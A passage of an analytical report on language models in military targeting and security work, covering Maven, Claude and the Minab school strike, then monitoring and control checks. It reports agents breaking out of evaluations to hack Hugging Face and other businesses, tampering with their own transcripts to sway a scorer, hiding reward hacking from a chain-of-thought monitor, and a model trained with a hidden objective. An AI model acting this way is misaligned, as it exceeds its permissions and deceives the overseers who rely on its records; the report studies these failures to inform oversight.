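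The models in these studies also made decisions or stood in for a whole team. A commander who receives advice can reject it, ask for another option or notice that it rests on a false report. The harm depends on how often commanders do this, which none of the four studies measured. An experiment could give some officers a model's advice and others none, plant an error in part of the advice, and count how many officers acted on the error. This would test officers and models together, as an armed force would use them in targeting support, for instance.

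Players in a wargame also usually receive a short, clear account of the situation in which nearly every sentence matters. In a real crisis, reports are late, contradictory and sometimes planted by the enemy, and staff have to decide which ones to show the model. The work on threat reports suggests that such material is much harder for a model than a tidy summary. A model may also treat a wargame as a story, since its training text contains many crises that authors wrote to be dramatic. Nobody can tell from the game alone whether the model would respond the same way in a real crisis.

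Findings about sensitivity to wording carry over from simulated to real crises better than findings about aggression, because the right course in a crisis should not depend on which of two equivalent sentences a staff officer types. A staff can test its own model for this sensitivity using its own documents.

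## Observed use in military and cyber work

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces planned their air campaign using the Maven Smart System, software that ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. Officials have published figures on the scale of the campaign but have said little about what Claude contributed or how often it was wrong. This missing information matters more because a missile strike hit a school on the first day of the campaign.

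### What Maven does and what Claude does

Project Maven began in 2017, and its first main task was to find possible targets in hours of drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, the data company Palantir has since built a platform that puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it by 2024. The platform divides the work roughly like this:

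| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Finding and labelling objects in satellite and drone images | Computer-vision models |
| Summarising documents, answering questions, looking for patterns in the detections and drafting courses of action | A language model |
| Combining the data and ranking the aircraft or weapons available for a strike | Palantir's software |
| Checking the labels, choosing the target and ordering the strike | People |

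Sean Batir, Maven's former technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has said that language models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, though there is no independent way to check those interpretations. An unnamed NGA official credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision, but neither figure measures accuracy.

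Accounts of the Iran campaign differ on how much Claude did. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven as a whole can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a summary can lead an officer to propose a target. A few examples from the Pentagon could settle the matter, but it declined to give Breaking Defense any for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

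Claude may not have been the only language model involved. CSIS writes that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language features to date, but eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports sworn testimony from the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, about xAI's "Grok Gov Model". The government submitted the testimony in June to fight an environmental lawsuit over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, so it had a reason to stress the model's military importance.

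### What the target counts show

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) cites Central Command figures of 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days and said the military had used Maven for strike missions throughout the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the total included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

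All these figures are for targets that the military struck, whether or not a language model proposed them. The United States had listed many fixed sites in Iran long before the war, so staff may have used Maven mainly to schedule strikes on them. The share of the 13,000 targets that a model first suggested is unknown.

It is also hard to tell how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100. But Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the opening of the campaign as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If he was also counting targets, American forces hit about 500 in a day more than a decade before Maven existed. The two comparisons may be based on different measures, but they can't both describe the gain from the software.

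The military relied heavily on language models during the war. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent to some 20 billion tokens. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, so the peak works out at about 250,000 tokens per user, as much as a heavy user of a commercial service might consume in a day. The total doesn't show how much of this text concerned targets or how much anyone read.

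The pace limits how long people can spend on each decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people work in parallel. CSIS cites exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If half of each group were on duty at any time, the larger cell could spend 24 hours of staff time on each of 1,000 targets in a day, and the smaller one about 14 minutes. This is only an illustration, because the number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public and some of the review took place before the war.

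### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard base, or inside it by some accounts. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

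The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) summarises an Associated Press investigation which found that at least one American missile had hit the school. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

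The best-supported explanation for the strike on the Iranian school is that the targeting data were out of date. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the military's inquiry was likely to reach this conclusion. Albergotti's sources, who are former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, describe how it could have happened. The base had probably been on a target list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers review. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources, including Iranian business listings, mentioned the school. Analysts either missed this information or did not add it to the database.

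People would normally have reviewed the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

None of the findings reported so far attributes the strike to a language model. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". The last phrase could refer to computer vision, Claude or the staff's trust in Maven as a whole. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the strike a human error. It also infers, from how the military works rather than from any finding about Minab, that AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking the target, modelling the strike or matching weapons to it.

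The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members. It also relays a CNN report that the military put off a review of the intelligence. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

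Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can, and an internet search would have found the school. This is plausible if someone had told the system to search for schools near each target, but a language model that only summarised the existing target file would have repeated the outdated entry.

### Whether human approval is enough

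The Pentagon's main assurance is that people remain in charge. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley said at an AI conference that humans and machines both make mistakes, and argued that they could reduce errors by checking each other.

Witnesses questioned this assurance on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. They told members of Congress that human approval may not guarantee control when AI identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon, Palantir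 or an AI company, so the hearing presented the concern well but did not test it.

One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. Suppose a system makes N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of wrong recommendations that people approve is then

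wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − c)

If 1 per cent of 13,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who caught nine in ten of the errors would approve 13 wrong targets. If haste meant they caught only half, they would approve 65. By the same formula, a new system that allowed ten times as many strikes and halved the share of errors that got through would still produce five times as many wrong strikes. Supporters who called it more accurate and critics who said it had led to more deaths could both be right.

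The military could not estimate c from its reviewers' rejection rate alone. A rejection rate of 1 per cent could mean that 1 per cent of the recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught them all. It could also mean that 10 per cent were wrong and reviewers caught only a tenth of them, which would leave 9 per cent of all recommendations both wrong and approved.

More time helps a reviewer only if they have other information to check against. By Albergotti's account, reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old satellite photos with new ones had little reason to doubt that the site in Minab was military. An extra hour with the same file would probably have changed nothing. Similarly, an officer who reads only a model's summary of a report can check whether the summary makes sense but not whether it left out a mention of a school.

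### Automation bias

Time pressure and poor information are different from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. One way to measure it is to give similar staff the same cases with and without the machine:

automation bias = P(accepting a wrong target when the machine recommends it) − P(accepting it without a recommendation)

Subtracting the second figure matters because people also approve wrong targets without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, and that little or no AI was involved.

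Kane and Chaudhry call automation bias well documented in research on human-machine teams. They argue that language models could make it worse by writing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. The argument is reasonable, but they give no rate of automation bias among officers who use Maven, and neither do the accounts of the Iran campaign. Kane and Chaudhry also describe the opposite danger, that operators who don't know how a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it.

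Pentagon data on computer vision give some idea of how much accuracy analysts could lose by accepting a system's labels uncritically. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These old figures predate improvements to Maven and don't measure Claude's performance, but they show that human review can add a great deal of accuracy if the reviewer actually looks at the image.

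Language models make this harder to measure. An analyst can check an image label against the image in seconds, but properly checking a summary of 40 intelligence reports may mean reading all 40. That would take most of the time the summary was supposed to save, so staff under pressure have a strong reason to skip the check.

### Comparing strikes with and without AI

Cooper has said that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The target counts support his claim about speed. Whether the decisions were smarter depends on how often strikes went wrong and how often they would have gone wrong without the tools.

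Nobody has published an error rate for the targets. If Minab had been the only mistake among 13,000 targets, the rate would be less than one in 10,000. But the UN mission also condemned the strike on the sports facility, and the Arms Control Association notes media reports of damage to other civilian sites. The White House called all the targets legitimate. The known cases are therefore only a minimum, and mistakes in remote places or on closed bases may never become public.

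The second figure is harder to obtain, because no similar campaign took place without Maven. The best available comparison is with an earlier period. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased when the military introduced it. This is a useful check on the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and their locations may have changed at the same time. The Somali experiments also came years before Maven had a language model.

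Changes in staffing make a comparison with earlier wars even less certain. Lawfare describes a Pentagon programme that began in 2022, hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and included instructions to use AI for that purpose. RUSI believes that later cuts to this work probably contributed to the strike in Minab. If strikes became more dangerous to civilians while AI use grew and civilian-protection staff shrank, the outcome alone can't show how much each change contributed.

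Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, wrong strikes often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up these errors. For each strike, the military could record what the software recommended, what the reviewer changed and what later turned out to be at the site. It would then have some of the data for estimating both e and c, even if it kept the records secret. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

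### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Two days before the war began, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude without certain limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company supported military use with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical for defence but that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today.

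Claude's use in Maven did not obviously conflict with this position, because people still approved the strikes. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing military uses. He said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not delayed the armed forces' adoption of the model.

The statement gives no error rate, test result or definition of failure, so outsiders can't judge how far the systems fall short. Anthropic knows its models better than any customer does. It has a reputation for safety to protect, but it also risked losing a large customer by limiting what it sold, which makes it less likely that the warning was a sales tactic. The judgment also fits the evidence from tests. Models' advice in simulated crises changes with the wording of a question, and even a long run of successes is weak evidence of how a system will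 handle rare cases or an enemy who tries to deceive it. Albergotti's sources likewise said that language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions on their own.

The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "any lawful use", but did not publicly argue that the models were reliable enough. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. But he also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*).

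The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could rule out a military use of AI than about what the military should do in 2026. The Pentagon argues that elected governments and the law should set limits on force, and that a supplier who can withdraw a tool might endanger an operation. Anthropic argues that the law can lag behind the technology. Amodei's example was that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Using a model in weapons can also be lawful in principle even though nobody has shown that the particular model is reliable enough.

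The Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to drop its limits. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in another. The Pentagon then applied the label, which requires Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in their work for it, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and CSIS describes the results so far as mixed.

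According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This makes it less dependent on any one company's terms but doesn't settle whether the models are reliable, because each new model needs its own tests. By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 on a single kind of task would take about 3,000 error-free cases per model, or 24,000 for one model from each of the eight companies. Kane and Chaudhry add that a Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, but that it has not expanded its capacity to evaluate them to match.

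Their evidence that the models are unreliable is weaker than their argument for testing. They cite hallucination rates of 27 to 85 per cent from HalluLens, but Bang and colleagues measured those rates in 2024 models that answered obscure questions without documents. Claude had documents to work from in Maven, and nobody outside the programme knows its error rate on that task. That lack of information is a better reason to demand tests than old results from a different task.

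### Measuring use in cyber teams

Cyber teams should be easier to study than armed forces, because they handle many similar cases and can often establish later what happened. Amodei's mention of cyber operations, though, comes without any figures on errors or on the time people spend checking. For a team that uses a model to triage alerts, those two figures need to come together:

time saved per alert = time by hand − time to check − (share of answers redone × time to redo one)

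Suppose an alert takes ten minutes to investigate by hand. An analyst spends three minutes checking the model's verdict on each alert and finds an error in one of every ten, which they then investigate by hand. This adds an average of one minute per alert, so the model saves six minutes. If the analyst starts to trust the model and checks for only 30 seconds, they may notice an error in just one of every 50 alerts. The recorded saving rises to 9.3 minutes, and a manager who looked only at time saved would see an improvement, although the model is no better and more of its mistakes get through because of automation bias.

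Surveys also miss model errors that analysts never noticed. A team can estimate the error rate more accurately by having a second analyst investigate a random sample of alerts without seeing the model's verdict. The sample should include alerts the model dismissed, which nobody would otherwise review.

Investigators of a cyber incident may also have to rely on what models wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined the agents' written reasoning to work out why, and concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. This conclusion is less certain than the record of what the agents did, because a chain of thought can fail to reflect a model's actual reasoning.

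## Checks and rules that have been proposed

No single check makes a language model reliable enough for every security task, so a team has to combine several. These are the main candidates:

| Check | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | Confirms an answer without trusting the model | Errors in inference |
| Confidence threshold | Sends uncertain cases to a person | Errors in inference |
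| Reading the chain of thought | A person or a second model looks for signs of trouble | Hidden reasoning and wrong steps |
| Inspecting internal activity | Software looks for warning patterns inside the network | Hidden reasoning |
| Retesting after a change | Reruns old cases and adds new ones | Knowledge interference |
| Limits on action | Blocks some actions and requires approval for others | None directly, but reduces the harm from all three |

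### Independent checkers

The easiest independent check on code is static analysis, in which a program searches the code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the code and watches what it does. Static analysers don't depend on the model's explanation, but they can miss many flaws. In 2022 Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested several of them on real vulnerabilities in C programs, and single tools missed between 47 and 80 per cent. Combining tools cut this to between 30 and 69 per cent, but raised the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points. People had written the code in that test, so the tools may do better or worse on mistakes typical of language models.

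Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee, because it proves that a program has a stated property for every possible input. It used to take too much labor for most software. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, had taken about 20 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the labor required, but a proof still depends on its assumptions. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the processor worked correctly. Similarly, a proof that no outside address can reach a backup server does not cover an intruder who logs in through a permitted machine.

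A checker also has to be truly independent. If a model misreads a requirement and then writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

### Confidence and the option to decline

When no checker exists, software can accept answers for which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold and pass the rest to a person. This works only if the model reports its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common benchmarks discourage this because they give no points for either a wrong answer or declining to answer, so a model scores best by always guessing.

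They propose announcing a threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and declining earns none. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent sure.

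OpenAI published an example of how declining to answer can reduce errors on short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini declined 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, while its share of right answers was only two points lower, at 22 per cent. But when it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. The questions were deliberately hard and the models had no search tool, so the figures don't represent ordinary work.

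A confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer depends on how reliable the model's confidence is, and Mezzi and colleagues found that models were overconfident when reading threat reports. A security team can set the threshold using its own closed cases instead of relying on the percentages the model reports. This helps with ordinary errors but much less with attackers, who try to make an intrusion look so routine that the model is confident it is harmless. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to decline, so the team has to set the threshold again after an update.

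### Reading the chain of thought

Monitoring a model's chain of thought could catch a bad plan or a mistaken step if the model writes it down before acting on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The researchers came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from government and universities.

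Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds to the argument that difficult tasks force models to write out their reasoning. Current models also struggle to keep information out of that text, even when instructed to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, claims only that the text often correlates with the model's high-level reasoning (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

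In the best-known measurement, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025 used one model to monitor another that was cheating on programming tasks during training, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95 per cent of the systematic cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a broader set of tests, including one type in which researchers change something in an agent's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the agent's behaviour changed. This resembles a hint test, but it measures what a reader can work out, not just what the model mentions.

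*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. The system was not running on the agents involved at the time. OpenAI tested this after the event and has an interest in showing that it already had the remedy, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote a great deal about what they were doing.

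According to Henry, METR found that agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. The agents had tampered with about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the changes METR found were small, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. A monitor therefore needs to read a copy that the model can't access.

Even a protected copy may become less useful. Korbak lists four threats:

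- Training may make the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers may train a model to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.
- Training aimed at something else, such as the final answer, may have the same effect indirectly.
- New designs may let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

When Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor, penalising it for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without stating its intention. The AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2 December 2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that their limits are still poorly understood.

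These results mostly concern misconduct, which is easier to recognise in text than an honest mistake. A monitor can search for text about escaping a test environment, but a model that wrongly concludes a login is harmless may write nothing suspicious. Reading the chain of thought is therefore more useful for monitoring agents that act than for helping analysts check whether an estimate is right.

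### Looking inside the network

Inspecting a model's internal activity would avoid relying on what it writes. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in that activity. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they judged this insufficient for a robust defence. At that setting, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 100 false alarms, and a probe trained on staged deception may miss other kinds. High test scores can also mislead, as with Jia and Mu's classifier, which appeared near-perfect but had partly learned the wrong thing.

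In a more realistic exercise the same year, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. The successful teams also used the training data and ordinary questioning, so the exercise doesn't show how much inspecting the network contributed. It suggests that an agency buying a model needs more access than a normal customer gets.

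Nobody seems to have inspected the internal activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability or of the model's internal activity. Interpretability tools might not have helped much, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written seven months earlier that most techniques struggle with large models acting in complex environments. Even if a reliable probe showed that a model wasn't deceiving anyone, the model could still be wrong, and an agency could still use it for a job it was never suited to.

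### Retesting after every change

Retesting applies to new prompts, search tools, document collections and compressed versions of the model, as well as to new parameters. The Department of Defense's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, a guide for software teams, recommends versioning prompts as carefully as code and being able to return to an earlier model.

Customers of a hosted model may not know when it has changed and needs retesting. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same product name. The model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. It improved on some other tasks, so the drop doesn't mean it had become worse in general.

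A team that retests after replacing a model can still miss new errors if it looks only at average accuracy. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and its replacement gets 955. The replacement might have corrected 30 errors and introduced 25 new ones. If analysts had learned where the old model failed and were checking those cases by hand, the 25 new errors would be more dangerous than the 30 old ones. The team should therefore list every answer that changed from right to wrong and look for a pattern.

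### Limits on what a model may do

The remaining check, which assumes that the others will sometimes fail, is to require a person's approval for some of the model's actions. A team might let a model read logs and quarantine a suspicious file, which is easy to reverse, but require approval before it disconnects a server. Limiting approval to a few actions also helps the reviewer pay attention to each one. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 5 per cent need approval, the reviewer has 20 decisions to make. If all 400 needed approval, automation bias would probably lead the reviewer to approve most of them without properly checking.

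The limits have to hold even if the model tries to get round them. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several containment failures from 2026, including one in which Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses. A model can ignore an instruction in its prompt not to use the internet. Removing the network connection is a much stronger limit, but it also prevents the model from doing any work that needs a connection.

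### What NSPM-11 requires

American policy asks for some of these checks without specifying them closely. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, replacing a Biden-era memorandum. It rests on four pillars:

| Pillar | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay |
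| Adaptation | Use commercial and open-source models from varied suppliers, and build or customise where these don't suit |
| Assurance | Make sure systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable or materially change them without government approval |
| Accountability | Hold commanders and agency heads responsible, and respect privacy and civil liberties |

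Steerability here means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability means being able to monitor its operation and results and to correct them. The list does not include explainability, so an agency could satisfy all four terms with a model whose reasoning nobody understands, provided the model performed well and someone could stop it.

The assurance pillar calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. A model that summarises every report in under 200 words may pass verification but fail validation if it leaves out a report's mention of a school. The memorandum sets no error rate and no minimum number of test cases.

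The ban on changes without approval could improve reliability, because a supplier could no longer silently replace a tested model. It could also slow urgent repairs. A supplier that discovers a model has stopped flagging one kind of attack would need the government's consent before materially altering the system.

Many of the details depend on later documents. Counting from 5 June, the 90-day deadline fell on 3 September and the 120-day deadline on 3 October:

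| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex |
| 3 September | Draw up a plan for computing resources, including an AI test range |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation |
| 3 October | Develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance |
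| 3 October | Update procurement so that agencies can take on new models quickly |

In early December 2026 there seemed to be no public version of the revised directive, the governance policy or the test methods, but officials may still have met some of the deadlines. The memorandum requires them to submit the test methods for review by 3 October and to publish them only where appropriate, so the methods may exist in classified form. A delay to the directive is easier to see, because the Pentagon published both the 2012 and 2023 versions.

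### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version remains the public rule until the Pentagon replaces it. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the directive sets testing requirements and says people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. It also requires the technology to be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant personnel. A language model would have difficulty meeting this last requirement, which goes further than NSPM-11.

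NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. However, a separate Department of Defense manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon therefore already had some test procedures in 2026, though the manual took effect before most current models existed.

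A larger gap is in the definition of a weapon. Maven helped staff choose targets in Iran, but people approved the strikes, so the software was not an autonomous weapon under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would bring more of the decisions leading to a strike under weapons rules. It would also be hard to decide where those rules should stop, since a language model that summarises reports can influence a strike without selecting anything. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

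The Pentagon is meanwhile building the organisation that will use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The memo sets dates for nominating a commander and consulting Congress. If the revised directive comes much later, the command will have to base its first plans and purchases on the 2023 rules or on guesses about the new ones.

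### The argument over speed

The government argues for fast adoption by pointing to the harm done by delay. The White House memorandum says bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed adoption and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, while competitors deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It presents advanced AI as a way to protect troops and carry out precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. It also aims to close the gap between the models available to the public and those national security staff can use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that agencies need to meet surging demand.

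The argument is persuasive because GPT-6 Astra broke into a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into every time. A defender who has to use last year's model may therefore face an attacker with a much better one. An old model also makes errors while its replacement is awaiting approval.

Kane and Chaudhry accept part of this, calling the Pentagon's removal of barriers over the previous 18 months long overdue, but they think it was only half of what was needed. They criticise the rule that models be adopted within 30 days of release, which comes from the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless a law imposes them. They argue that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works, and that shortening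 the tests makes this worse.

They also say that NSPM-11 mandates the deployment of new models within a month, but its public text contains no such rule. It calls for access "without delay", and its only 30-day limit is for reports on waivers for companies whose contracts an agency would otherwise have to end. Their complaint that the memorandum named no office to carry out assurance and directed no money to it is stronger, although the memorandum does assign named officials to write the test methods and the assurance strategy. It doesn't establish who will test each model or guarantee the money to do so.

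Whether 30 days is enough depends mostly on how a team scores the answers. Suppose it wants 3,000 test cases for each of 20 kinds of task, enough to support a claim that the error rate on each is below one in 1,000 if the model makes no mistakes. Software that can compare the answers with stored ones might finish the 60,000 cases in a day or two. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each answer, the work takes 15,000 hours, or about 90 experts working full time for the month. The rule is therefore most dangerous for open-ended advice, where good answers are hardest to recognise.

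A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Imagine that the old model is wrong in 4 per cent of cases and the new one in 2 per cent, but that the new one has a probability q of a hidden fault that would raise its error rate to 20 per cent. Its expected error rate is

2(1 − q) + 20q = 2 + 18q per cent

This is below 4 per cent if q is less than about 11 per cent, so immediate adoption would reduce the average number of errors if hidden faults are rare. But in that average, a badly worded summary counts as much as a strike on a school. For tasks where one error can kill people, even a small q may be too high.

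A compromise would be for agencies to adopt new models quickly for work that people can easily check, and to run them alongside the old model on other tasks without acting on their answers. Staff would get early experience and testers would get real cases. This fits the aims of NSPM-11, which directs agencies to combine rapid experimentation with validation, but it would require exceptions if officials applied the 30-day rule to every use.

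Former officials disagree more about how the memorandum will be carried out than about its text. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents separate assessments by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the National Security Agency, calls the standard precise but only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the administration admits. His main doubt is whether this White House will respect the checks on which human accountability depends. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to civil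 liberties as lip service.

### Rules for code that AI writes

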